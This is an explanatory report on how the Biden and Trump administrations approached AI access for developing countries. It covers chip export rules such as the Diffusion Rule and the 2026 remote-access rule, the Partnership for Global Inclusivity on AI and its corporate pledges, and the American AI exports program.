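# How the US government under Biden and Trump approached AI access for the Global South

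## What access to AI requires and how US chip rules limit it

Since 2024 the US government has tried two ways of bringing American artificial intelligence to developing countries. Under President Joe Biden, the State Department and eight technology companies launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI in September 2024, and the companies pledged credits, training and money. Under President Donald Trump, the Commerce Department promotes the sale of complete American AI systems through an export program that Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Both administrations have also controlled who may buy the most advanced AI chips, which limits what either effort can offer.

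The developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania are often called the Global South. The term is a political label with no fixed list of members. It includes Malaysia, which has a large data center industry, and Chad, where most people have no electricity at home.

### What a country needs in order to use AI

AI runs on compute, meaning the chips, servers and data centers used to train and run models. A country can use AI without owning compute. A clinic in Malawi can use a model in Virginia if it has a working internet connection, a device and a way to pay. Hosting a data center domestically is much harder, because a large one needs as much power as a small city, without interruption.

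Besides compute, using AI requires a model. Some companies sell access to their best models but don't release the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these open-weight models. Most models have learned mainly from text in English and a few other widely written languages, so someone has to gather text and recordings in languages such as Hausa and Quechua before models work well for their speakers. Collecting this data and adapting models to a country's schools or tax office require skilled people and money.

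How much of this a country controls depends on the kind of access it gets. Compute credits are prepaid allowances to use a company's cloud or AI models. They are free to the recipient, but they expire or run out, and they don't include any hardware. A government or firm can also buy the same service at the ordinary price, for as long as it can pay and the seller is willing to sell. Owning the hardware lets the owner decide what runs on it, but the owner must also power it, repair it and eventually replace it. The ability to build, adapt and govern AI systems at home depends on engineers, universities and regulators at least as much as on chips. Capacity building is the usual name for efforts to create that ability by training people and strengthening institutions.

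Most of the world's compute is in rich countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, used data from the research firm SemiAnalysis to estimate that the United States alone had over 50% of AI data center capacity, and over 75% when combined with 18 close partners. The remainder included China's capacity as well as that of the entire Global South. In SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2027, North America had roughly four times the planned capacity of Asia and the Pacific, Latin America had less than either, and Africa had no category of its own.

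Several US bodies can widen or narrow access. The State Department negotiates with foreign governments and led the Partnership. The Commerce Department can do both because it runs Trump's export program and its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need an export license and who gets one. The export finance agencies (the Export-Import Bank and the US International Development Finance Corporation) lend to, insure or invest in projects abroad. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) could pay for connectivity and training as foreign aid until the Trump administration dismantled it in 2025.

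### The Diffusion Rule

Less than four months after asking companies for voluntary pledges, the Biden administration set binding export limits. On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it.

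Under the basic requirement, anyone exporting an advanced chip to any country would need a license or an exception. Officials measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more counted as advanced, and so did some smaller chips with very dense circuitry. Weaker chips, including Nvidia's H20, did not count against the limits described below, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025).

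Commerce then sorted countries into three groups, which commentators soon called tiers. The first tier was the 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips freely once they had certified that they met certain conditions. None of the 18 was a low-income country. The third tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which included China, Russia and Iran but also some very poor states such as Haiti, Somalia and Sudan. The existing strict rules still applied to this tier, and officials would deny licenses by default.

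All other countries, including most developing ones, fell into the middle tier. Harithas noted that this grouped India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland with Yemen. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defense think tank IDSA, drew the same contrast between Singapore and Yemen.

Buyers in the middle tier had three main routes to advanced chips:

- **Small orders.** Each buyer could import up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year without a license. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to pass the certificate on to the bureau. These orders did not count against the country's cap.
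- **Licensed orders under a country cap.** Officials would presume to approve licenses until the country had received 790,000,000 TPP in total for 2025 through 2027, and would refuse them after that. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100%.
- **Approved data center operators.** A company based in the middle tier could apply to become a "National Validated End User". It could then build up a much larger stock of chips, which rose quarter by quarter and did not use up the country's cap.

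To turn these figures into chips, take Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time. It performs about 989.4 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989.4 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,830. Dividing each limit by that number gives the following:

| Limit | TPP in the rule | Divided by 15,830 |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 H100s |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | about 49,900 H100s |
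| Country cap with full increase | 1,580,000,000 | about 99,800 H100s |
| Approved operator, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | about 100,000 H100s |
| Approved operator, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 319,900 H100s |

The rounded numbers match those in the White House fact sheet issued with the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), companies seeking approval as operators had to make verifiable commitments on physical and computer security and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for example through mass surveillance. Four federal departments reviewed each application. Harithas added that applicants would be questioned closely about their ties to Chinese suppliers, an expensive problem in countries that had bought Chinese network equipment because it was cheap.

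The rules were looser for American cloud companies. With a single approval, a company from the first tier could build data centers in most of the world, as long as it kept no more than 7% of its total AI computing power in any one country outside that tier, and no more than 25% in all such countries combined. US companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A middle-tier country could therefore host more American-owned computing power than it could buy under its own cap.

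### The case for the rule and the case against it

Commerce officials justified the limits on security grounds. They expected the most capable models to help people develop weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and run mass surveillance, so they wanted the models, and the large chip clusters needed to train them, kept where theft was unlikely. They also pointed to Chinese companies that had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was needed. A limit on every country would leave fewer spare chips to divert. For approved operators, officials deliberately set the limits to lag about 12 months behind the cluster size they thought the most advanced models would need.

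They also tried to show that the rule was compatible with development. Its text cites the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and the rule put no new restriction on using advanced models over the internet. Open-weight models also stayed free of controls, though the weights of the most powerful closed models now needed a license. Of the kinds of access above, the rule affected owning hardware in bulk and training models near the frontier, but had little effect on credits or purchased services.

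Critics objected that the rule would still keep most of the world behind. Harithas rejected the defense that few of these countries were serious contenders in AI anyway, arguing that telling a country it would never have won is very different from telling it that it may not try. He expected resentment and a drift toward open-weight models, where Chinese developers were strong. He also calculated that the country cap would shrink from about 50,000 H100s to some 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Because the cap was an amount of computing power, the smaller number of faster chips would have done the same work, but a country held to that amount would have fallen further behind as the frontier advanced.

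The rule's caps would rarely have affected poorer countries. Harithas priced 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, even the small-order exemption would cover about $42 million of chips per buyer per year, more than most universities or ministries in low-income countries can spend on them. The White House maintained that the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell below the exemption limit. The caps mattered most to middle-income and rich members of the tier with large data center plans. Harithas named Malaysia, which had been on course to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026, along with India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

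The rule would have affected poorer buyers in less visible ways. The small-order exemption did not cover sales through distributors, which are often the only sellers available to small buyers in small markets. A cap on a regional hub could also have raised prices for neighbors that rent compute there. But some countries stood to gain. Since October 2023, exporters had needed a license to ship even one advanced chip to certain destinations, including Armenia, Azerbaijan and Bahrain, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The exemption would have loosened the rules for those three countries, but it would have meant new paperwork for most of Africa and Latin America, which had not needed a license before.

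### The rescission and the rules in late 2026

None of these effects had time to appear. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that Commerce would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Officials promised a replacement, and the administration went on to negotiate chip deals with individual countries.

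For eighteen months, the government left the Diffusion Rule in the regulations without enforcing it or issuing a general replacement. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear during this period which parts of the rule still applied. This may have left a gap for Chinese companies. Quartz (2026) described the question, first raised by Reuters, of whether their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had bought top Nvidia chips without the necessary licenses. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replied that the non-enforcement policy had never covered sales to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, and that exporters still needed a license for those sales wherever the chips were going.

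The rules now in force date from November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement and the caps. It is only a partial successor, since nothing in it assigns each country a quota. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

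A developing country's access to advanced chips now depends on whether the US requires a license for sales there. The US has restored the older license requirements for the countries that had them before 2025. It has also imposed requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the Commerce Department sees a high risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere, and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Most of Africa and Latin America is in neither group and, on paper, has freer access than the Diffusion Rule offered. A company in Kenya or Peru can generally buy advanced chips without a license, in any quantity, provided that it is not acting for a Chinese owner or another restricted buyer.

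In the five newly listed countries, exporters don't need a license for chips that go to companies headquartered in the US, as long as they report the sales. An American cloud provider can therefore equip a data center in São Paulo without a license, while the supplier of a Brazilian-owned competitor has to apply for one. This favors buying AI as a service from an American company over owning the hardware.

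The remote-use provisions apply worldwide. China cannot legally buy the best American chips, but its companies have been able to rent them abroad. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that the Singapore-based company Megaspeed supplies Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China or another embargoed country. That is about 758 H100s, at 15,830 TPP each. Sites that pool their computing count as one, and an operator that takes on such customers later also needs a license. Operators that already serve them above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media companies are exempt.

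This removes or at least delays a class of paying customers for countries that hope to attract data centers, and Commerce has warned that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or stricter chip licensing. The interim rule is open to public comment until January 19, 2027, so its thresholds and country list may still change. It also applies to the Trump administration's own export offers, because the packages that Commerce promotes abroad must comply with export controls like any other sale, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025).

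## The Biden partnership with AI companies: pledges, funding and outcome

Many poorer countries could afford little of the technology covered by export controls, and for them the Biden administration turned first to aid. In September 2023, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting in New York, the US government announced $15 million in foreign assistance to help countries develop and govern AI in ways that advance the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Two months later, Fick (2023), the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, told a Senate committee that private companies had followed with investments that "far exceeded" the government's own. A year after the announcement, the department tried the same approach on a larger scale.

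### Two UN resolutions

Meanwhile, the United States and China each took a resolution on AI to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the American one first, without a vote, on March 21, 2024, after US diplomats had worked on the text with more than 120 countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The American resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), calls on members to help developing countries with connectivity, training, financing and the use of data and compute. It also calls on them to transfer technology, but only "on mutually agreed terms", so no government or company has to share technology against its will.

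China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), followed in the UN General Assembly on July 1. It has the same condition on technology transfer but is more specific about capacity building, with joint research laboratories, training centers and courses. It also supports a central role for the UN and calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that Washington's plan to restrict US investment in Chinese AI did not fit that description, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Still, each country backed the other's resolution. Neither resolution is binding or came with funding.

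The State Department was also competing with China for influence. That summer it invited bids for a $3 million project to train officials and civil society groups around UN meetings on AI. The money came from the Countering PRC Influence Fund, and the project was meant to show "visible U.S. leadership on AI" at UN institutions, according to the department's *Building Capacity for Responsible, Inclusive, and Rights-Respecting Approaches to AI*.

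### What the Partnership was for

Secretary of State Antony Blinken launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI on September 23, 2024, during the UN General Assembly meeting. Eight companies joined the State Department: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The partnership had three aims, which Blinken called compute, capacity and context. Compute mostly meant access to AI models, credits and software tools rather than hardware. Capacity meant technical training, and context meant building local datasets, including for indigenous languages.

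In his launch speech, *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Advancing Sustainable Development* (2024), Blinken said that making AI more inclusive was "not an act of generosity" because it served the national interest and American firms. Diseases, rising temperatures and food crises cross borders, he argued, so the United States gains if people elsewhere can use AI against them. He also expected useful applications to come from people with first-hand experience of a problem, wherever they lived.

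The government released two guidance documents the same day. The Global AI Research Agenda set out principles and priorities for AI research with other countries, and the AI in Global Development Playbook described steps that aid agencies and their partners could take to use AI for development.

### The eight pledges

The table sorts the main pledges in the State Department's *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024), the fact sheet issued at the launch. It also includes the $500 million in free services that Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, announced from the stage, which the fact sheet omits.

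| Company | Pledge | Kind | Link to the Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $10 million in cloud credits | Credits | Expressly for it |
| Amazon | Free AI training for 2 million more people by 2025 | Training | Worldwide program |
| Anthropic | Up to $1 million in access to its Claude models, for government projects | Credits | Expressly for it |
| OpenAI | An initial $1 million in credits, plus training, through a new OpenAI Academy | Credits and training | Launched with it |
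| Google | $10 million toward the aims of its memorandum with the State Department | Not specified | Expressly for it |
| Google | $120 million for AI education; $275 million for AI projects and research | Training and grants | Broader programs; these sums appear to include the $10 million |
| IBM | Up to $45 million in expertise and technology by the end of 2028 | Grants in kind | Extension of an older program |
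| IBM | AI training for 2 million people by 2026 | Training | Earlier commitment |
| Meta | More than $10 million in 2024 and 2025 to support use of its Llama models | Grants, training and advertising credits | Worldwide program |
| Microsoft | More than $12 billion in 2024 and 2025 for data centers, connectivity and training | Mainly commercial investment | Presented as its contribution |
| Microsoft | More than $500 million in free technology and compute for nonprofits | Credits and free services | Announced at the launch |
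| Nvidia | $10 million a year in training | Training | Expressly for it |
| Nvidia | More than $60 million in cloud credits for startups in 2024 | Credits from its partners | Existing program |

Companies expressly pledged about $12 million in credits to the Partnership: $10 million from Amazon, up to $1 million from Anthropic and an initial $1 million from OpenAI. Divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, that would be about $90,000 each.

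Microsoft's $12 billion is a thousand times as much, but most of it would pay for data centers that the company would own and sell access to. A local data center can still help a country, for example by letting its banks and hospitals use cloud services without sending data abroad. But the company chooses to build where it expects enough customers.

Some of the sums predate the Partnership. Google's James Manyika told the audience that the company had announced the $120 million "just the other day". Microsoft and Meta counted spending from the start of 2024, almost nine months before the launch. The size of Nvidia's training pledge is unclear. Its representative and the fact sheet both gave $10 million a year, but Berry's post on the company's blog, *NVIDIA Partners for Globally Inclusive AI in US Government Initiative*, gave "approximately $10 million" without saying that this was annual.

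The State Department put the members' combined commitment at "more than $100 million" and did not break the figure down. The total probably excludes Microsoft's $12 billion. The $12 million in credits, Google's $10 million, one year of Nvidia's training and Meta's $10 million add up to $42 million. The government's own $33 million, described below, brings the total to $75 million. The department must have counted something else to pass $100 million, such as IBM's $45 million or further years of Nvidia's training. In the fact sheet, the members "commit" the money. By January 2025, the department was using weaker language, writing in a flyer that they had "announced plans to provide" it.

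### The government's own money

Blinken told the audience that the State Department and USAID would spend $33 million on AI development, but the fact sheet was less definite. It said the department "intends to provide" $10 million to support the Partnership's aims, including access to compute credits, "subject to the availability of funds", and "plans to provide" the other $23 million "working with Congress".

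Little of the $23 million was for access to AI. Over $12 million was for programs that use AI to promote democracy, human and labor rights, and justice. About $5 million was for academic, professional and cultural exchanges that build AI skills, and over $3 million was for work against disinformation and online hate. The rest included $1.2 million for an AI policy framework in the Americas and $1.3 million for USAID's work on responsible AI. Ministries looking for compute therefore had at most about $22 million to share, counting the companies' $12 million and assuming all of the department's $10 million went to credits.

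### What a voluntary memorandum requires

According to the fact sheet, Google signed a memorandum of understanding with the State Department that day. Such a memorandum usually records what each side intends to do. Unlike a contract, it ordinarily gives nobody the right to sue for the money, so a company that delivers late or not at all mainly risks its reputation. The fact sheet sets no common deadline or penalty and does not require the companies to report what they delivered. Because Anthropic promised "up to $1 million", it would have kept its promise even if it gave much less.

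The government can leave the partnership just as easily. In 2025 the State Department ended Biden-era memoranda with European governments on countering disinformation by notifying them that it was withdrawing, according to The Decoder's *The State Department is withdrawing from anti-disinformation pacts with European partners*.

The main advantage of a voluntary agreement is speed. The department did not need a new law or rule, so it could launch the Partnership with less than four months of Biden's term left. The companies also owned the models and commercial cloud services the department wanted to share, and the government had nothing comparable. SIIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, praised the Partnership as a new form of public-private cooperation. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches New Era in Public-Private Partnership* (2025)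 credited such partnerships across the government with more than $97 billion in outside money since fiscal year 2021. That total includes commitments, so it does not show how much partners delivered.

The main objection is that recipients have no claim on the companies and may come to depend on them. Okolo (2026) warned in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*, an analysis for Lawfare, that companies can withdraw or redirect their programs when their strategy, trade rules or profits change. Recipients can also become dependent when a company keeps its promise. A health ministry that builds an advice service on donated credits has to start paying when they run out or rebuild the service on another model. CSIS's *An Open Door* described a related fear in developing countries that, without the ability to adapt models or build their own, they will be caught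 in "a new cycle of digital colonialism". Meta's pledge carried less of this risk because its Llama models are open-weight.

The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, called for accountability mechanisms for companies. Even under a voluntary agreement, the State Department could have taken a modest step in this direction by asking the companies to publish each year who had received credits and how much each recipient had used.

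### What happened after the launch

By mid-January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term, the State Department was seeking projects, and applicants had until January 31 to express interest. Turkey's Council of Higher Education, YÖK (2025), advertised the call on January 17 and linked it to the department's $10 million, but the terms suggest a narrower offer. *Apply Now* (Vota, 2025), a post on the aid technology site ICTworks, reported that at least one project leader had to be affiliated with a government. The project also had to require Claude subscriptions, Anthropic credits or credits for Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers Claude. Vota concluded that the call probably concerned Anthropic's pledge of up to $1 million.

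On January 20, eleven days before the deadline, Trump took office and ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development assistance. This put the State Department's $10 million in doubt. Amazon and Anthropic could still give away their own credits, but the department was collecting the applications.

The effect on USAID's existing AI programs is better documented. On March 10, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the administration was canceling 83% of the agency's programs. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* (2025) cited an employee who had received a termination notice and who said the canceled contracts included one for detecting tuberculosis from the sound of coughs and another for a famine early warning system. The administration also ended USAID's work with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, on teaching responsible computing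 in Kenya, South Africa and other countries, which was the kind of capacity building the Partnership had promised. Mozilla said that the program had helped more than 30,000 students in the US and abroad, and that the cuts put $1.8 million of federal funding at risk. It looked for other money to continue in Kenya, India and South Africa, while plans to expand to Colombia and Ghana became uncertain.

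In July 2025 the State Department dismissed diplomats and experts from its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which had issued the $3 million call of 2024. In a January 2026 article, Okolo wrote that the dismissals effectively split the bureau apart. Okolo also described the Research Agenda as "non-operational" and the Partnership first as having "unclear status" and later in the article as "inoperational". Both descriptions of the Partnership could be right if its work stopped without anyone formally ending it.

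Web searches turn up no project selected under the Partnership, no credit delivered through it and no notice of termination. Companies may have handed out credits without announcing them, and federal spending databases may list awards that nobody publicized. The department has moved the fact sheet to its archive for 2021 to 2025, which is routine after a change of administration. Nothing comparable has replaced the Partnership, at least in Africa. Munga (2026), in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, wrote that "a structured U.S.-Africa AI partnership has yet to emerge".

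The cyberspace bureau still offers money for training, now with American sales as an explicit goal. The State Department's *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption* offered $4 million to one US-based organization, with applications due by May 11, 2026. The winner would help foreign governments write AI strategies, remove regulatory barriers and train officials, possibly with cloud credits. The bureau wants these countries to become partners "who will ultimately purchase and integrate American AI technologies", and it will count the resulting deals and their value. The 2024 call was also partly about China, but it measured success mainly by people trained, meetings held and policies improved. The new money comes from the aid budget for fiscal year 2024, which Congress passed under Biden.

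### What the companies did on their own

Several members of the Partnership have continued related work without the State Department. OpenAI has run its Academy as a free online training site, though it is unclear how much of the initial $1 million in credits reached developers in poorer countries. Microsoft has committed about $50 billion to AI infrastructure in the Global South by the end of the decade, according to Ratna's Fox Business opinion piece *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy*. Like the earlier $12 billion, this is mainly investment in the company's own business.

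Non-Western governments were still asking for wider access to AI capacity and a greater say over its rules at the UN in September 2026, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). Pakistan supported calls to slow the development of the most advanced models but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

The closest successor to the Partnership's work on local data is a coalition that began the same month under the Gates Foundation. Its 60 initial signatories include Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation. *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (Gates Foundation, 2026) describes their aim of making AI usable in those people's own languages, in speech as well as text. Google was already funding one such effort, Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours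 of speech from across all of India's districts. Like the Partnership, the coalition is voluntary, and its governance was still unsettled at the launch. But *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) reports that a secretariat will track what each signatory has promised.

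## The Trump export program: how packages are chosen and promoted

The Trump administration's main effort to spread American AI abroad relies on sales rather than donations. On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, and Trump signed Executive Order 14320, directing the Commerce Department to create a program for exporting complete AI systems.

In his order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, Trump says he wants to export AI to secure America's "continued technological dominance", get the world to adopt American technologies, standards and "governance models", strengthen ties with allies, and make other countries less dependent on AI from US adversaries. The Action Plan has a similar purpose. The business news site PYMNTS described a key part of it as an effort to entrench US technology in as many of the world's AI systems as possible.

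The order mentions healthcare, education and agriculture as examples of applications that companies could sell, but helping poorer countries develop is not among its aims. These countries may still benefit, because US officials want to keep out Chinese technology and so have a reason to compete for customers there.

The order also makes the Secretary of State responsible for a government-wide export strategy. This includes helping partner countries write "pro-innovation" rules and analyzing foreign regulations that may put American products at a disadvantage. A foreign law requiring hospitals to keep patient records inside the country could count as such a regulation, even if it was passed to protect patients.

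### What companies have to offer

Commerce's export promotion branch set out the rules in April 2026, in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). It invited applications from pre-set consortia, which are standing groups of companies that offer a full-stack package to foreign buyers in general. They did not need to have a customer yet. A package has to cover five layers:

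1. Hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, networking and cloud services
2. Systems for preparing and labeling data
3. AI models
4. Security for the models and systems
5. Applications for a particular field, such as healthcare, farming or government administration

The consortium must be able to supply all five, but a buyer can choose to take only some of them. Because cloud services count toward the hardware layer, a package may include no hardware that the buyer would own. Commerce has since selected a package from the software company Salesforce. As Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, it runs on the company's own cloud architecture and combines data tools, AI agents and models from Salesforce and others. A customer would apparently rent a service rather than acquire a data center.

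Each consortium needs a lead company, the "anchor member", with experience selling abroad. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States, and cannot be the US subsidiary of a foreign group. Other members can be foreign, so a Nigerian software company could supply the application in a package but not lead the consortium.

Commerce favors hardware made in the United States. Officials presume that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the value of its hardware layer comes from US manufacturing. They count US parts, assembly and related services, so an American brand alone is not enough. The executive order had only asked companies to describe how much of their hardware came from US factories.

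The rules for models depend on whether the weights are open. The owner of a closed model must be at least 51% American. A French or Indian developer can supply an open-weight model if an American-owned company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. But Commerce will not accept open-weight models from developers based in a "country of concern" or with a majority owner there. That legal category includes China, so the rule excludes the Chinese open-weight models that Harithas expected many countries to turn to under the Diffusion Rule.

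Companies from countries of concern also cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners in a consortium. An African telecom operator with a Chinese majority owner, for example, could not help install the package. The call has no rule about Chinese equipment the buyer already owns.

There is some room for governments that want a leading role for their own companies. In exceptional cases, Commerce can approve a package in which a foreign company is the largest hardware supplier or provides the AI models. The International Trade Administration calls such companies National Champion Enterprises. The exception applies only in the company's home country, so a Kenyan data center operator could take this role in a package for Kenya but not in one for Uganda. The consortium still needs an American anchor and has to explain how the foreign company's role would serve US interests. (News reports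 have also used the phrase for American companies. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*, described a plan to give more than two dozen of them that title and help them sell abroad.)

### How Commerce decides and what it offers

Each applicant names at least one target country or region, describes the foreign competition there and explains how the package would serve US interests. It also lists the federal support it wants. Officials first check that the application is complete, which should take 14 business days. Commerce then consults the State, War and Energy Departments and the White House science office, and aims to decide within 60 days whether the package is in the national interest. Unsuccessful applicants can revise and resubmit their proposals.

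Officials consider whether a package follows the program's rules, whether it advances the executive order's aims, and how well it handles national security and cybersecurity. They do not have to consider how much the buyer's country would gain. They use no scoring formula and can approve any number of packages.

Training, local partners, and supporting infrastructure such as electricity and fiber-optic cable are optional parts of an application. In many poorer countries, they would determine whether the system works. Training was one of the three aims of the Biden partnership.

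An approved package receives a designation, which puts it on a "menu" that US officials present to foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration promises each designated package at least one of the benefits below, but only when officials judge this to be in the US interest.

| Possible benefit | What Commerce does not guarantee |
|---|---|
| Introductions to foreign officials and support in winning a deal | Any particular form of advocacy, or that a buyer will choose the package |
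| A place at the program's events | Exclusive support, since Commerce can also back rival consortia and companies outside the program |
| Priority review of export license applications | Approval of a license |
| Priority referral to federal agencies that offer finance | A loan, insurance or technical assistance |

The order directs federal agencies to support the packages with loans, guarantees, equity investments and insurance as far as the law permits, but each agency still applies its own lending standards. According to the Commerce Department's *AI Consortia*, officials will also help arrange deals with "trusted foreign buyers", though the page does not define "trusted".

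Faster licensing would rarely help buyers in most of Africa, where advanced chips generally need no license. It could be more helpful to a locally owned data center in Brazil or Indonesia, whose suppliers now need a license under the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule.

### An invented example

Suppose an African health ministry wants an AI system to read chest X-rays and answer nurses' questions, and an American consortium offers it a package with $100 million of hardware. If US manufacturing accounts for $55 million of that, or 55%, Commerce presumes under the rules of the April call that the package has enough US content. It can still reject the package for other reasons.

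If US manufacturing accounts for only $45 million, the package loses the presumption, but Commerce does not automatically reject it. Officials may ask the consortium to make changes. Replacing $6 million of foreign equipment with American equipment at the same price would raise the share to 51%. If the American equipment cost more, the consortium would have to accept a lower profit or pass the difference on to the ministry.

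Adding American equipment without removing other equipment would take about twice as much, because the total grows too. If the consortium adds *x* million dollars of American equipment, the American share becomes (45 + *x*) / (100 + *x*), which reaches 0.51 when *x* is about 12.2. The ministry's hardware bill would then exceed $112 million, including $12 million for equipment it had not asked for.

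Designation does not come with a discount or a grant, whatever the American share. The ministry would have to pay for the hardware and any data tools, models, security and applications it wanted. It would also need a building, reliable power, an internet connection, repairs and eventually new machines. If the consortium had left out training, the ministry would have to arrange that separately, and might also need to pay for recordings in local languages.

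A US agency might offer a loan, but this would spread the cost over time and usually add interest. The ministry could avoid most of the initial expense by renting cloud capacity instead of buying servers, but it would then have to keep paying for as long as it used the system.

### From the order to the first 33 packages

Trump's order gave Commerce 90 days to set up the program, which launched on the 90th day, October 21, 2025, according to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases*. Commerce then asked companies for information and extended this stage in November at the industry's request, so it didn't announce a call for proposals until almost eight months after the order. Under Secretary William Kimmitt said in that announcement, the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), that continued American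 leadership depended on exporting AI "to allies around the world".

Companies could apply from April 1 to June 30, 2026. They submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). Before announcing the results, Commerce renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, in line with the administration's term "Super Intelligence".

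On November 16, Commerce designated 33 consortia, or 42% of the applications. It may still be reviewing some of the others, since Stan described the 33 as a first group. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counted 19 anchor companies, including IBM, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Several of the 19 lead more than one consortium.

Commerce took longer to decide than it had intended. It planned to spend 14 business days on an initial check and 60 days on the decision, so a review of an application that arrived on the last day would have ended around September 19. Commerce announced its choices about eight weeks after that. The 60 days were a nonbinding target and began only once officials considered an application complete, so requests for missing information may explain part of the delay.

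IANS noted that designation gives a consortium access to government support but does not give it an export contract. Articles by IANS and Stan named companies behind the packages but not the countries they hope to sell to, and reported no sales to developing countries. Both articles appeared within three days of the announcement, too soon for most governments to have bought anything.

Commerce also negotiates large AI deals outside the program. On November 23, the Commerce Department (2026) announced that it would authorize the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, to Qatar through 2028. Up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate there, and the rest are for Qatar's national AI company. The announcement does not mention the Exports Program. Qatar is rich enough to negotiate a purchase of this size directly with Washington, which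 few developing countries could do.

Commerce set November 30 as the opening date for applications from on-demand consortia. Companies form these groups for a particular deal and need to supply only the layers it requires.

### The criticism that the program lacks direction

Before the first deadline, Winter-Levy and Tawil criticized the program in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Just Security, 2026), though they support its basic purpose. They think China cannot yet offer complete AI systems as advanced as American ones, but can combine the chips it is able to export with other technology infrastructure and state support. They fear China could become the default supplier in much of the developing world, as it did for some countries' 5G networks.

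Winter-Levy and Tawil mainly object that Commerce has let companies decide which countries matter. The call names no priority markets, does not define the national interest, and explains its four selection factors in fewer than 70 words. They suspect that Commerce has no view on priorities, does not want to defend its view in public, or plans to accept whatever markets companies propose.

Winter-Levy and Tawil also doubt that federal support will change much. Companies tend to propose markets where they already expect to do well, so Commerce may claim credit for deals that would have happened anyway. The first project to appear under the program's name was an AI data center in South Korea, a close ally with an advanced technology industry and established American suppliers. Winter-Levy and Tawil see little reason for the government to help American companies sell there.

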